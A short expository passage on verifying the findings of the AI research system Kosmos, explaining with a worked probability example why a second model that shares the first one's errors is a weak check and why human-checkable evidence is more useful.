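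The Kosmos developers ran a similar risk when they checked some of its discoveries. They had Kosmos's own data analysis agent test the claim five times, and all five runs agreed. This is decent evidence that the calculation is repeatable, but much weaker evidence for the interpretation, because every run could contain the same misinterpretation, just as two proof checkers with shared code can contain the same bug. The developers also used data from other laboratories, which is a better safeguard against a fluke in the original data.

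Shared errors can make a second model much less useful as a check. In a rough example, 58% of the first model's interpretations are right, and the second model accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 81% of the interpretations it accepts are right. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones because it shares most of the first model's misconceptions, only 64% are right.

A second model is more useful when asked for something a person can check. Its opinion that an interpretation is sound adds little, but it might find a passage in the cited paper that contradicts the interpretation, a rival explanation with a different prediction, or a random set of genes that does just as well. The reader can then read the passage or run the comparison without trusting either model.
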